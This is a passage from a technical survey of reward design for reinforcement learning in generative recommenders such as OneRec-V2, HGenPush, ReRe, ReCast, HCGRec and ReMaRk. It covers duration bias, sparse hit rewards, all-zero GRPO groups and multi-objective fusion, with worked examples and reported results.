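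However, a watch-time prediction should keep part of the effect of video length, because a longer video can keep someone watching for longer. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan (2022) separates this effect from length's influence on which videos the system shows, which is the only part that needs removing.

The usual way to correct watch time for video length is to compare videos of similar length. Zheng and colleagues subtract the average watch time for videos of the same length and divide by the standard deviation. But the corrected watch time is still ambiguous. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work on YouTube Shorts, note in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that a long viewing may mean enjoyment or passive consumption, while a short one may mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else.

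### Likes, follows, comments, purchases and dislikes

Likes and dislikes are stronger evidence, but people use the buttons very differently. If one viewer likes half of what they watch and another likes one video in a thousand, the first contributes 500 times as many positive examples per video watched. A model trained on raw likes mostly learns the tastes of people who press the button often. People can also like a video because others did, a distortion that *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* calls conformity bias.

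*Mend the Measurement Gap* describes a conventional YouTube ranking model that tries to separate preference from other influences on each signal. One part of the model predicts each signal from the video's length, the session and the user's general tendency to respond. The other part models what remains, using three hidden variables for consumption, active response and whether the response is positive or negative. The final ranking score omits the active-response variable because a tendency to react is not evidence of preference unless the reaction's direction is known. Comments, for example, can be hostile. When a sparse signal is missing, training skips it instead of counting it as a negative. In a live test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

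When a viewer follows an author, the follow may reflect many earlier videos and only partly the one on screen. A model that attributes the whole follow to the current video will overrate ordinary videos by popular authors.

A purchase is better evidence of preference than a click because it costs money, but purchases are rare and can come long after the recommendation. If training counts every product that hasn't sold yet as a failure, the model learns to recommend cheap products that people buy quickly. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) adds predicted feedback to the real clicks, likes and purchases in its reward, because the real ones are too sparse and late for stable training. RedMall's reward also combines real feedback with a ranking model's predictions. According to *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), most generative recommenders use clicks, cart additions and orders only indirectly, through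 a separate ranking model's score.

### OneRec-V2's duration-aware reward

OneRec-V2, an item-token model like its predecessor, takes rewards directly from users' reactions to the videos they saw. The reward is based mainly on watch time because that is the densest signal and correlates closely with time spent in the app, Kuaishou's most important online metric (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). The reward corrects for video length in three steps.

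First, it sorts the user's past viewings into buckets by video length. The bucket number for a video lasting *d* seconds is

*b* = ⌊log_β(*d* + ε)⌋

where β sets the width of the buckets, ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and the brackets mean rounding down. With β = 2, one bucket covers videos of 16 to 32 seconds and the next covers 32 to 64. Long videos are scarce, so widening buckets keep more of them together.

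Second, it compares the new viewing with the user's own viewings in the same bucket:

*q* = (past viewings in the bucket that were no longer than this one) / (all past viewings in the bucket)

Third, it ranks all the scores in a training batch. A viewing with explicit negative feedback gets an advantage of −1, however long it lasted. Any other viewing gets +1 if its score is in the top quarter. The rest get 0 and have no effect on the weights.

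Take a user with ten past viewings in each of two buckets:

- Videos of 16–32 seconds: 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 17 and 22 seconds watched.
- Videos of 32–64 seconds: 3, 5, 9, 14, 20, 28, 33, 40, 47 and 55 seconds watched.

The user now watches four more videos. Suppose that *q* has to exceed 0.8 to be in the batch's top quarter.

| Length | Watched | *q* | Dislike? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
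| 20 s | 18 s | 0.9 | no | +1 |
| 50 s | 25 s | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| 24 s | 1 s | 0 | no | 0 |
| 60 s | 58 s | 1.0 | yes | −1 |

The 20-second video beats the 50-second one, even though the user watched it for seven fewer seconds, because 18 seconds is an unusually long time for this user to watch a video that short. As the third row shows, a video isn't penalized when a user leaves after one second, so the model learns what to avoid only from the few users who press dislike.

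The correction is incomplete because, within the first bucket, a 17-second video can't rank above the user's 22-second viewing even if they watch all of it. Narrower buckets would reduce the advantage of longer videos but leave fewer viewings to compare with. If a user has two past viewings in a bucket, a new one can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a very similar percentile in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*. They found such sparse histories in Kuaishou's public data and pooled similar users for part of their analysis.

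Liu and colleagues calculate a second percentile, which compares a viewing with other users' viewings of the same video. This removes the advantage of videos that hold nearly everyone's attention, whereas OneRec-V2's score keeps it. They tested both percentiles in conventional ranking models at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Ranking by the user's own percentile raised watch time by 0.25% and the number of videos watched by 0.05%. Ranking by the video's percentile raised them by 0.06% and 0.26%, respectively.

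### Why OneRec-V2 skips normalisation

OneRec-V2 uses +1, −1 and 0 without GRPO's normalisation by the group's mean and standard deviation. The report explains that its definitions of positive and negative examples are already strict, and that normalisation could make the optimisation inconsistent and reduce performance.

If Kuaishou users press dislike as rarely as VK users do, 10,000 viewings contain about 2,500 positives and three dislikes. Normalising all 10,000 rewards would turn each 0 into −0.58, so the model would learn to recommend thousands of videos less, though their reward was meant to be neutral. Normalising only the positives and dislikes would be worse, because each positive would shrink to 0.03 and each dislike would grow to −29. In a batch without dislikes, every positive would equal the mean and get an advantage of zero.

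Fixed values avoid these swings, but they give the three dislikes very little weight against 2,500 positives. Negative examples can still destabilise training when the model already gives a disliked video a very low probability, so OneRec-V2 pairs the reward with a new loss called GBPO.

### Learning from the model's own recommendations

Kuaishou tested the reward on a version of OneRec-V2 with half a billion parameters. One experimental group was trained only on reactions to videos that the traditional recommendation pipeline had chosen. The other was also trained on reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, including those of the model under test. This became possible once OneRec was serving a quarter of all traffic. Both groups used about the same number of training examples. The figures are changes relative to the first OneRec.

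| Metric | Kuaishou, pipeline only | Kuaishou, with own recommendations | Kuaishou Lite, pipeline only | Kuaishou Lite, with own recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% | +0.159% | +0.353% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% | +0.396% | +0.104% |
| Video views | −0.901% | +0.716% | −2.231% | +0.575% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% | −0.534% | +4.956% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% | −4.860% | +5.067% |

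With pipeline data alone, people on the main app watched fewer videos but spent about 2% longer per view (watch time divided by views). When the data also included the model's own recommendations, time per view hardly changed, and people watched more videos and interacted with them more. The reward formula was the same in both groups and doesn't count views, likes or comments. Its effects therefore depended heavily on whether the feedback covered the model's own recommendations.

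The report attributes the improvement to a feedback loop in which the model learns from the results of its own recommendations. This is plausible. Training on pipeline data promotes videos that held people's attention when the pipeline chose the audience, but that data doesn't show what happens when OneRec recommends them more widely. Once the data includes OneRec's own recommendations, a video that it shows to the wrong people drops out of the top quarter and stops earning +1.

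A difference in off-policy correction could also explain the result. This correction needs the probabilities of the old system's recommendations. OneRec records its own, but the traditional pipeline is too complex for Kuaishou to recover its probabilities, so the team sets the ratio between new and old probabilities to 1. Pipeline examples therefore get no correction for how often the pipeline showed each video. Matveev and colleagues handle the same difficulty by estimating the old system's probabilities, which Kuaishou could have tried. Because the test changed both the source of the feedback and the quality of the correction, it can't separate their effects. Copying the pipeline's habits is a less likely explanation for the fall in views, since the pipeline produced more views than OneRec in the earlier live tests.

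The deployed OneRec-V2 learns only from this kind of direct feedback, although training on a reward model's scores led to more likes and comments in Kuaishou's comparison.

### Rewarding what happens after the click

Push notifications make clickbait especially tempting, because the user has only a short message to go on. *HGenPush*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a small item-token model that chooses videos and authors for Kuaishou's notifications. Its supervised training uses clicks. The reinforcement learning stage then looks at the session that follows a click and gives each video the user watched a score:

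| What the user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Watched long enough to count as a valid play, visited the author's profile or lingered in the comments | +2 |
| Liked, followed, shared or commented | +1 |
| Left quickly | −2 |
| Pressed dislike | −5 |
| Reported the video | −10 |

Points from different rows add up. Each group consists of up to 50 videos from one session. The user watched all of these videos, so the method needs no new rollouts or reward model.

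Suppose a user opens a notification and watches four videos. They play the first properly and like it (+3), leave the second quickly (−2), play the third (+2), and leave the fourth quickly and dislike it (−7). The mean is −1 and the standard deviation 3.94, so the advantages are 1.02, −0.25, 0.76 and −1.52. Unlike OneRec-V2, HGenPush penalises a quick exit. It also normalises within the group, which is safer here because the scores vary more and come from the same person. But the penalty for the second video depends on the scores of the other three. If the fourth video had received +2 like the third, the second video's advantage would have been −1.69 instead of −0.25.

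The weights reflect a judgement about which signals matter most. A valid play earns twice the reward of a like, even though likes are rarer and more deliberate, so the model will favour watchable videos over ones that a few people love.

Liang and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which gave clicked videos more weight in supervised training if people watched them for longer. The hit rate for the model's first 100 candidates fell from 39.6% to 33.9%. With the post-click reward, it was 39.4%. The test counts matches with clicks, so it favours methods that stay close to the click data and would penalise a model that deliberately avoided videos people click on but find disappointing.

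In live tests, adding the post-click reward increased viewing time from notifications by 0.43%, completed plays by 0.90%, likes by 0.75% and forwards by 7.57%. If only completed plays had risen, the model might have been choosing shorter videos, but viewing time rose too. Compared with Kuaishou's production system, the version without the reward raised daily active users by 0.126% and the click-through rate by 0.998%. With the reward, the gains were 0.153% and 1.075%, so rewarding what people did after clicking didn't lower the click-through rate. The complete system, which also recommends authors, achieved gains of 0.181% and 1.577%.

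## Rewards computed from logged histories, and groups that all score zero

OneRec-V2 can learn from reactions to its own recommendations because Kuaishou runs the app. Most academic researchers have only logs, so they use the hit reward, which is 1 if the model names the item that the user chose next and 0 otherwise. It needs no reward model, and a policy can raise it only by predicting the log better. But the hit reward is almost always zero. These researchers also have to test on logs, so all the gains in this section were measured offline. Neither the reward nor the test gives credit for good items that the log doesn't contain.

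### How often a group teaches nothing

If each of the 16 rollouts in a group independently has a 2% chance of matching the logged item, the chance that all of them miss is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, and every advantage in such a group is zero. Another 24% of groups contain exactly one hit. That rollout gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the other 15 gets −0.26, so the update depends on one chance hit. The remaining 4% of groups contain two or more hits.

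A group in which every output misses gives GRPO no learning signal, even if misses are penalised. Ding and colleagues give a hit a positive reward and a miss a negative one, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so 16 equal penalties all become zero. Early in their training, 80–90% of samples produced no hit.

Larger groups help only when the model has some chance of generating the target item. If that chance is 2% per rollout, a group needs 35 rollouts before it is more likely than not to contain a hit. But users aren't equally predictable. If the chance is 20% for a tenth of users and zero for everyone else, the average is still 2%, but at least 90% of groups contain no hit, however large they are. Real training may be closer to this case. According to *ReCast*, the share of all-zero groups in OpenOneRec's reinforcement learning fell only from 88% after 1,000 steps to 85% after 40,000.

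Real rollouts aren't independent either, since random draws often repeat the same few items. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of filling a group of 16 in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Their method, ReRe, trains a pretrained half-billion-parameter language model to name products by title. On Amazon's industrial products, ordinary random sampling gave an HR@10 of 0.145. Drawing 24 titles and keeping a varied 16, including the logged one if it came up, gave 0.154. Beam search, which avoids repeats, gave 0.171.

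Tan and colleagues could even skip SFT when they restricted beam search to real titles. Reinforcement learning from the raw language model reached an HR@10 of 0.171 on industrial products and 0.113 on toys, compared with 0.155 and 0.099 when it started from an SFT model. So Ding and colleagues' argument that a general-purpose model would almost never earn a reward doesn't hold everywhere. The industrial and toy catalogues contain only 3,685 and 11,251 products, and the model probably already had some information about many of them. On Yelp, where the items are local businesses, skipping SFT lowered HR@10 from 0.050 to 0.041.

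### Penalising confident mistakes

The hit reward treats every wrong item alike. ReRe adds a penalty that is largest for the wrong items that the model ranks highest. If ρ is an item's rank within the group, by probability, then

penalty(*y*) = −(1/log(ρ + 1)) / Σ (1/log(ρ′ + 1))

where the sum runs over all the wrong items in the group. The logged item gets no penalty, and the full reward is the hit reward plus the penalty. The penalties in a group always add up to −1.

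Suppose the policy ranks toner first for the shopper with the printer, and the log shows black ink.

| Item | Model's rank | Advantage, hit reward only | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | 1 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.88 |
| Black ink (logged) | 2 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Envelopes | 3 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Desk lamp | 4 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.38 |

The penalty shifts most of the downward push onto toner, the only item ranked above ink. This helps if toner is a bad recommendation, but if the shopper would have been happy with it, the penalty lowers the best unlogged item in the group most. The log doesn't show whether the shopper would have been happy with toner.

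In a group of four items with no hit, the formula gives penalties of −0.39, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.17. The differences are small, but GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, which produces advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95. The group now produces a training signal, but that signal trains the model to prefer its fourth choice to its first, with no evidence about either. An implementation can avoid this by switching the penalty off when a group has no hit.

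### Rewarding near misses

Another way to make the reward denser is to give partial credit. Tan and colleagues tested a semantic reward,

*r*(*y*) = similarity(*e*(*y*), *e*(*t*))

where *t* is the logged item and *e* is an embedding of the title from one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. Toner would now earn more than a desk lamp when the log shows ink. They also tested a collaborative reward, the score that a conventional recommender called SASRec gives to the item.

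| Reward | Industrial, HR@10 | Industrial, NDCG@10 | Toys, HR@10 | Toys, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit only | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.1086 | 0.0733 |
| Hit plus rank penalty | 0.1707 | 0.1256 | 0.1125 | 0.0762 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.0587 | 0.0394 | 0.0556 | 0.0307 |
| Collaborative score | 0.0889 | 0.0414 | 0.0437 | 0.0197 |

The rank penalty raised NDCG@10 by 3% on industrial products and 4% on toys. On industrial products, HR@10 rose by only about one hit in 4,533 test cases, so the penalty mostly moved the logged item up within the first ten. Switching from random sampling to beam search raised NDCG@10 by 17% on the same data, so the choice of items in the group mattered much more than the shape of the penalty.

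Both dense rewards failed badly when they replaced the hit reward. Tan and colleagues found that the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and they call this reward hacking.

For semantic similarity, part of the explanation may be that the reward favours compromises. Suppose the shopper is equally likely to buy ink or notebooks next, and the similarity between the two is 0.3. Recommending ink earns 0.65 on average. Recommending a box of assorted office supplies with a similarity of 0.7 to both earns 0.7, although the shopper never buys the box and it would earn zero under the hit reward.

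The test may exaggerate the damage because it counts acceptable substitutes as misses. But the semantic reward is highest for the logged item itself, so a model that had learned to maximise that reward would also score well on the test. The experiment tested partial credit only on its own, and adding it to the hit reward might work better.

Kong and colleagues use the same hit reward and rank penalty in MiniOneRec, which generates semantic IDs. In their ablation chart, this combination did best overall, and replacing the rank penalty with a collaborative score made the recommendations much worse. They mention semantic similarity as an option but don't report testing it. When both systems start from an SFT model, HR@10 on industrial products is 0.159 for MiniOneRec and 0.155 for ReRe, so this reward seems to work about equally well with IDs and titles.

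MiniOneRec also offers some evidence that a model trained with the reward learns more than the contents of one catalogue. Kong and colleagues trained a model on industrial products with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT, and tested it on office products. Its HR@10 was 0.089, against 0.073 for the language model before fine-tuning, reading the same IDs. But a MiniOneRec model trained on office products reached 0.163, so most of what a model learns from reinforcement learning and SFT doesn't transfer.

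It is less clear whether the rank penalty helps on other data. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with a plain hit reward and with the MiniOneRec recipe. The plain reward did better on 16 of 18 measures across three Amazon datasets, usually by a small margin. They also report that all the methods shared one reward function, so the MiniOneRec baseline may not have used the penalty.

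### Rewarding a whole ranked list

*Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) trains a language model with rewards from a downstream recommender. The model writes text, such as a search query, which a fixed retrieval system turns into a ranked list. The reward is a metric of that list, such as NDCG, so the model doesn't have to name the item itself.

If one query ranks the black ink third and another ranks it seventh, their rewards are 0.5 and 0.33, so GRPO can compare them even though both found the item. Getting the ink into the first *K* results is also easier than naming it exactly, so fewer groups should score all zeros, though a group still does if none of its queries finds the item. The reward still comes from the log, so a query that ranks excellent toner first gets no reward for the toner.

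### Adding the logged answer to failed groups

The log contains the answer that the reward counts as correct, even when no rollout does. Several fixes therefore add that answer to training.

Ding and colleagues do so with preference pairs. When all the rollouts for a history fail, their method, RISER, pairs the logged item with each wrong one and applies a loss called SimPO:

−log σ( β( *m*(*t*) − *m*(*y*) ) − γ )

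Here *m* is the average log-probability of the tokens in an item's title, and *y* is the wrong item. The loss resembles DPO's but has no reference model. The margin γ keeps the gradient large until *m* for the logged item exceeds *m* for the wrong one by a set amount. Groups with a hit still use GRPO.

RISER also changes GRPO training. It draws extra rollouts and removes duplicates, gives less weight to tokens that the earlier part of a title already determines, and restrains updates to tokens with unusually high probability and advantage. Ding and colleagues added these changes one at a time when training a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters that names video games by title.

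| Training | NDCG@10 | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.0444 | 0.0714 |
| + GRPO with the hit reward | 0.0539 | 0.0822 |
| + no length penalty | 0.0540 | 0.0820 |
| + extra rollouts without duplicates | 0.0561 | 0.0854 |
| + restraint on extreme tokens | 0.0573 | 0.0868 |
| + less weight on determined tokens | 0.0582 | 0.0896 |
| + preference pairs from failed groups | 0.0598 | 0.0902 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO, even though most samples had no hit at first. The preference pairs use all the failed groups, yet they raised HR@10 by only 0.0006, or three more hits in 5,000 test cases. Their effect on NDCG@10 was larger, at 3%. The pairs were added last, so the earlier changes may have already produced some of the improvement the pairs could have made. Even so, the failed groups seem to contain less useful information than one would expect from their number.

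The full method beat the strongest baseline on NDCG@10 by 34% on games, 9% on toys and 8% on books. Ding and colleagues gave every baseline the same additional training cases, so extra data doesn't explain the gains. On games, the method's HR@10 for the less popular 80% of items was more than double that of SFT alone.

A simpler response to groups that all score zero is to choose histories on which the model nearly succeeds. Ding and colleagues took cases where the SFT model ranked the logged item between 6th and 20th, and added 3,000 of them to the 10,000 used for reinforcement learning. On average, NDCG rose by 3.4% and hit rates by 4.7%. They didn't compare this with adding 3,000 random cases, so some of the gain may come from the 30% increase in data.

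### ReCast: one positive and one near miss

If all the rollouts in a group score zero, ReCast replaces the least relevant one with the logged item. It measures relevance by comparing each rollout's semantic ID, which has three codes, with the logged item's. Relevance is 0.1 if the first two codes match, 0.01 if only the first matches and 0 if the first doesn't match.

ReCast then discards most of the group. The best positive gets an advantage of +1, the wrong item with the highest relevance score gets −1, and every other item gets 0. If ink has the ID (7, 1, 4) and the group contains toner (7, 1, 9), envelopes (7, 3, 2) and a lamp (12, 5, 5), then ink replaces the lamp and training pushes toner down.

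For a repaired group, ReCast raises the log-probability of the logged item with a fixed weight, just as SFT does, but it also lowers the log-probability of toner. It is therefore closer to supervised learning with a hard negative than to exploration, at least early on, when 88% of groups need repair. Its ablation compares only variants of reinforcement learning. It would be useful to compare ReCast to continued SFT with the same negatives.

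The tests use OpenOneRec's benchmark and a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The figures below are the share of cases in which the first recommendation is a hit.

| Task | OpenOneRec's GRPO | ReCast |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 2.85% | 3.11% |
| Adverts | 1.38% | 1.60% |
| Products | 2.30% | 2.52% |
| Interactive recommendation | 8.60% | 9.70% |
| Recommendation for a given type of response | 0.41% | 0.56% |

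The paper's headline gain of 36.6% comes from the last row. Elsewhere, the paper gives the baseline for that task as 0.50%, which would reduce the gain to 12%. The share of cases with a hit in the first 32 results rose by 1% to 11%, depending on the task.

The reduction in computation is larger. On average, ReCast matched the baseline's 20,000-step performance in 4.1% as many steps. Each step was also faster, because ReCast computes gradients for two items instead of the whole group. With groups of 32 and an 8-billion-parameter model, the time per step fell from 372 to 77 seconds.

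After 20,000 steps, 56% of ReCast's groups contained a hit without repair, against 15% for the baseline. The gap on the held-out tests is much smaller, so the share of usable groups is a poor guide to how good the recommendations are. The paper doesn't explain why the held-out gap is smaller.

Repair also stops helping as models get larger. It contributed more than the contrast between the positive and the near miss at 1.7 billion parameters, but less at 8 and 14 billion, where repair alone slightly worsened some results. The paper suggests that stronger models generate enough hits on their own, so an inserted answer moves them away from what they would naturally generate.

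### Hints: revealing part of the answer

HCGRec, a method from Zhang and colleagues, shows the model only the start of the logged item's semantic ID. It uses the fact that the codes in a semantic ID run from broad category to detail. If the first code is wrong, later codes cannot correct the recommendation.

Before reinforcement learning, HCGRec has the SFT model generate 16 candidates for every training case. If none is a hit, it reveals the first code of the logged ID and tries again, adding one code at a time up to the first three of four. It keeps the shortest hint that produces a hit. During reinforcement learning, the model sees this hint and generates the remaining codes. The model gets no hints at serving time.

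Revealing the first code of the target ID can make all-zero groups much rarer. Suppose the 2% chance of naming the ink consists of a 5% chance of choosing its first code and a 40% chance of completing the ID from there. With the first code revealed, each rollout has a 40% chance of a hit, and the chance that a group of 16 contains no hits falls from 72% to 0.03%.

The model didn't choose the revealed codes, so GRPO shouldn't reward it for them. HCGRec applies GRPO only to the codes that the model generated and a small SFT loss to the hint:

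loss = GRPO loss on the generated codes + λ · SFT loss on the revealed codes

The default λ is 0.005. Values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked about equally well, while 0.1 made the recommendations worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested hints on a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters. By the end of training on art supplies, all rewards were equal in about 12% of groups with hints and 55% without them. On musical instruments, the shares were 17% and 63%. The effect on recommendations depends on how many results the evaluation counts.

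| Dataset | Measure | SFT | GRPO, hit reward | HCGRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | NDCG@10 | 0.0823 | 0.0960 | 0.0945 |
| Instruments | HR@50 | 0.1844 | 0.1681 | 0.1985 |
| Arts | NDCG@10 | 0.0870 | 0.0952 | 0.0956 |
| Arts | HR@50 | 0.1941 | 0.1906 | 0.2006 |
| Games | NDCG@10 | 0.0433 | 0.0467 | 0.0480 |
| Games | HR@50 | 0.1998 | 0.1815 | 0.2012 |

Ordinary GRPO improved top-ten results but lowered HR@50 below the SFT model's on all three datasets. HCGRec kept most or all of that improvement and reversed the drop in HR@50. This matters most if the recommender handles retrieval, since a later ranking model can promote an item in 40th place but can't recover one that is missing from the list.

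The top ten plausibly gained so little from all the newly usable groups because hints let the model practise choosing among items already in the right category. When it serves a real user, it also has to choose the category, and in the hinted cases only the small SFT term trains that choice.

Treating revealed and generated codes separately made little difference. A version with hints but without the SFT term scored higher than the full method on some measures and lower on others. Recomputing the hints during training didn't help consistently either, and it takes more compute than choosing them once.

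### Feedback in words

A score of zero doesn't tell the model what was wrong with a recommendation. A finance book may miss a reader's tastes entirely, while a fantasy novel may fail only because the reader already owns it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, add that missing explanation during training. Their method, VerRec, works with language models that generate semantic IDs:

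1. The policy recommends a group of items as usual.
2. A second language model plays the user. It reads summaries of the user's past ratings and of other people's reviews of each item, then writes a rating and a short review.
3. The policy reads the review and makes another recommendation.
4. GRPO trains on the original and revised recommendations together, with the hit reward and ReRe's rank penalty.

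The user's history and the item's reviews stop before the recommendation, so the simulated user can't see what happened next.

The policy won't have a review when it serves real users, so step 4 trains it to produce the revised items from the history alone. Without the review, those items may be very improbable, so Chen and colleagues replace the usual probability ratio for them with *p*/(*p* + γ), where *p* is a token's current probability. If γ is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets about eight times the weight in the gradient that it would get if the objective used *p* itself. This allows an unlikely but successful revision to still change the policy.

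Chen and colleagues report better accuracy and ranking on three Amazon datasets with two models, and more varied candidates during training. The reviews change which items the policy explores, but the hit reward still depends on matching the log. If the simulated user writes an enthusiastic review of toner but the log shows ink, toner still earns no hit reward. VerRec therefore addresses groups that all score zero, but good answers that don't match the log are still marked wrong. The reviews also depend on how well a language model can imitate a particular person from at most ten past ratings.

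### When several answers are right

Shopping logs can't be used to measure how often the hit reward penalizes a good answer. Online forums can, because several people often answer the same request. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Reddit threads in which users ask for film recommendations. On average, 5.3 people reply to a request, and 88% of the titles they suggest are each suggested by only one person.

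The standard method for this data, Rank-GRPO, trains a pretrained language model to write a list of 20 titles. It turns each reply into a separate training example and rewards a title only if the person who wrote that reply suggested it. If three people reply and only one suggests *Coherence*, the same list with *Coherence* at the top earns a point for it in one example and nothing for it in the other two.

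Li and colleagues call this responder noise. It accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages at the start of reinforcement learning. In 55% of the groups, every list received the same reward. That share fell to 12.4% when the reward counted titles from every reply instead of just one. So about three-quarters of the groups that gave no learning signal did so because the reward used a single reply as the answer key, even though their lists contained titles that somebody had recommended.

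The correction, ReMaRk, gives a title 1 point if anyone who replied suggested it and 0 otherwise. It also samples every request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO samples a request with 20 replies 20 times as often as a request with one.

An alternative is to average the replies, so that a title suggested by one person in 40 gets a reward of 1/40. At a fixed scale, averaging removes the noise without changing the expected update. But GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight lists contains that title and the others score zero, that list's advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the title. In one run without controls on list length, training with averaged rewards diverged. With those controls, averaging worked as well as ReMaRk on a 2-billion-parameter model, so the gain comes from pooling the replies and doesn't depend on the exact formula.

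After 2,000 steps, ReMaRk raised recall in the first 20 results from 21.0% to 22.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 24.1% to 25.5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. It was ahead in all ten combinations of model and dataset, including those with book and music data, and needed 25–53% as many steps to reach Rank-GRPO's level.

ReMaRk's advantage shrinks with longer training. When Li and colleagues trained both methods until neither improved, ReMaRk led by 0.14 points at 2 billion parameters, 0.83 at 4 billion and 0.08 at 9 billion, and only the 4-billion lead was statistically significant. Pooling mainly saves computation, as one would expect from removing noise, which slows learning but averages out over enough steps.

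Doubling the group from 8 lists to 16 didn't help Rank-GRPO, and discarding groups without a signal helped only slightly while tripling the time per step. Both approaches still treat the single reply as the correct answer and just draw more samples to find it.

The tests also count only titles that people suggested, which could favour a method trained on those titles. Li and colleagues therefore asked two language models to compare the lists without seeing the replies. These judges preferred the 9-billion-parameter ReMaRk model after 2,000 steps in 56% and 58% of comparisons. For the fully trained 4-billion-parameter models, the figures were 54% and 52%, too close to 50% to show a difference.

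A shopping log contains only one continuation of each history, so there are no other replies to pool. The closest equivalent might be to count any of the shopper's next several purchases as a hit. A toner recommendation would then count if the shopper bought toner a week after the ink, but not if they never bought it because no recommender had shown it to them.

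## Combining several objectives into one reward

A reward for matching the log has one component, because an item either matches or doesn't. Rewards based on what users do usually have several, and the update still needs one number per rollout. The simplest solution is a fixed weighted sum,

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where each *r*ₖ measures one objective and the weights are the same for every user and item. HGenPush's points, with 2 for a valid play and −5 for a dislike, are a sum of this kind. Researchers call the method scalarisation because it turns a list of numbers into a single one, a scalar.

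Suppose a recommender can show one of three videos.

| Video | Expected watch time | Chance of a like |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 s | 1% |
| B | 30 s | 5% |
| C | 25 s | 3% |

C is worse than B on both measures, so B has a higher weighted sum than C for any positive weights. A and B are both Pareto optimal, which means that no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Choosing between them requires an exchange rate between likes and watch time. A has the higher sum if a like is worth less than 500 seconds of watch time, and B does if it is worth more. Moving from B to A raises watch time but lowers likes, a pattern engineers call a seesaw.

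An option that maximises a weighted sum of objectives with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because any option that was better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher sum. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove the same in *Pantheon* for the training losses of a model that ranks Kuaishou's live streams. The result holds for every set of positive weights, so it doesn't settle which trade-off is right. A policy can be Pareto optimal whether it values a like as much as one second of watch time or as much as an hour.

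In practice, people settle it. Kuaishou's live-streaming service used to combine its predictions with a formula that engineers had adjusted for years. Cao and colleagues give a simplified version:

score = (1 + *P*(click))^α × (1 + *P*(long view))^β + γ · *P*(effective view)

Software can search for good values of α, β and γ, but it needs something to maximise, such as twice the ranking accuracy for clicks plus five times the ranking accuracy for long views. Experts choose these multipliers, so the search still depends on their judgement, even though they no longer set α, β and γ directly.

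### What a single objective leaves out

Rewarding a single objective avoids the need to choose weights. Kuaishou did this in its early tests of the item-token model OneRec, where the only reward was the predicted chance of a view (view-through). The *OneRec Technical Report* gives results for different numbers of videos generated at serving time, with watch time and video views shown as changes relative to Kuaishou's traditional recommender.

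| Videos generated | Reinforcement learning | Predicted view-through | Watch time | Video views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | no | 0.198 | +1.62% | −4.18% |
| 32 | yes | 0.214 | +3.17% | −9.87% |
| 512 | no | 0.244 | +6.32% | −15.54% |
| 512 | yes | 0.249 | +5.88% | −13.88% |

With 32 videos, reinforcement learning made people watch for longer in total but see fewer videos, and the time per view rose by about 8%. Fewer views mean that fewer creators get an audience and viewers have fewer chances to like or follow, though this isn't necessarily bad for the viewer.

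The reward explains only part of the fall in views, because views were already down before reinforcement learning. With 512 videos, the trade-off between watch time and views reversed. Watch time fell slightly and views recovered a little, even though predicted view-through still rose. A reward with one component therefore doesn't guarantee a gain even in the metric it is supposed to represent.

### OneRec's learned fusion

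OneRec's next reward, the P-Score (preference score), combines the objectives with a neural network instead of a handwritten formula. The network has a separate branch for each objective, such as clicks, long views and likes. A final layer reads all the branches together with representations of the user and the item, and outputs one number *p* between 0 and 1. Its training loss is

loss = −Σₖ *w*ₖ ( *y*ₖ log *p* + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − *p*) )

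where *y*ₖ is 1 if the user took action *k* and 0 otherwise. If someone watches a video to the end without liking it, the long-view term pushes *p* up and the like term pushes it down. The weights decide which push is stronger.

In live tests, training OneRec with the P-Score raised watch time by 0.21% on Kuaishou and 0.71% on Kuaishou Lite, compared with OneRec without it. Video views also rose by 0.17% and 0.35%, respectively. The view-through reward with 32 videos raised watch time more but reduced video views.

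Unlike these tests, a later one against Kuaishou's traditional recommender includes results for likes, follows and comments. It covered two versions of OneRec. One used only the generator, after training with the P-Score. The other also used the reward model at serving time to select from the generated videos.

| Metric | Kuaishou, generator alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Kuaishou Lite, generator alone | Kuaishou Lite, with selection |
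|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Video views | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

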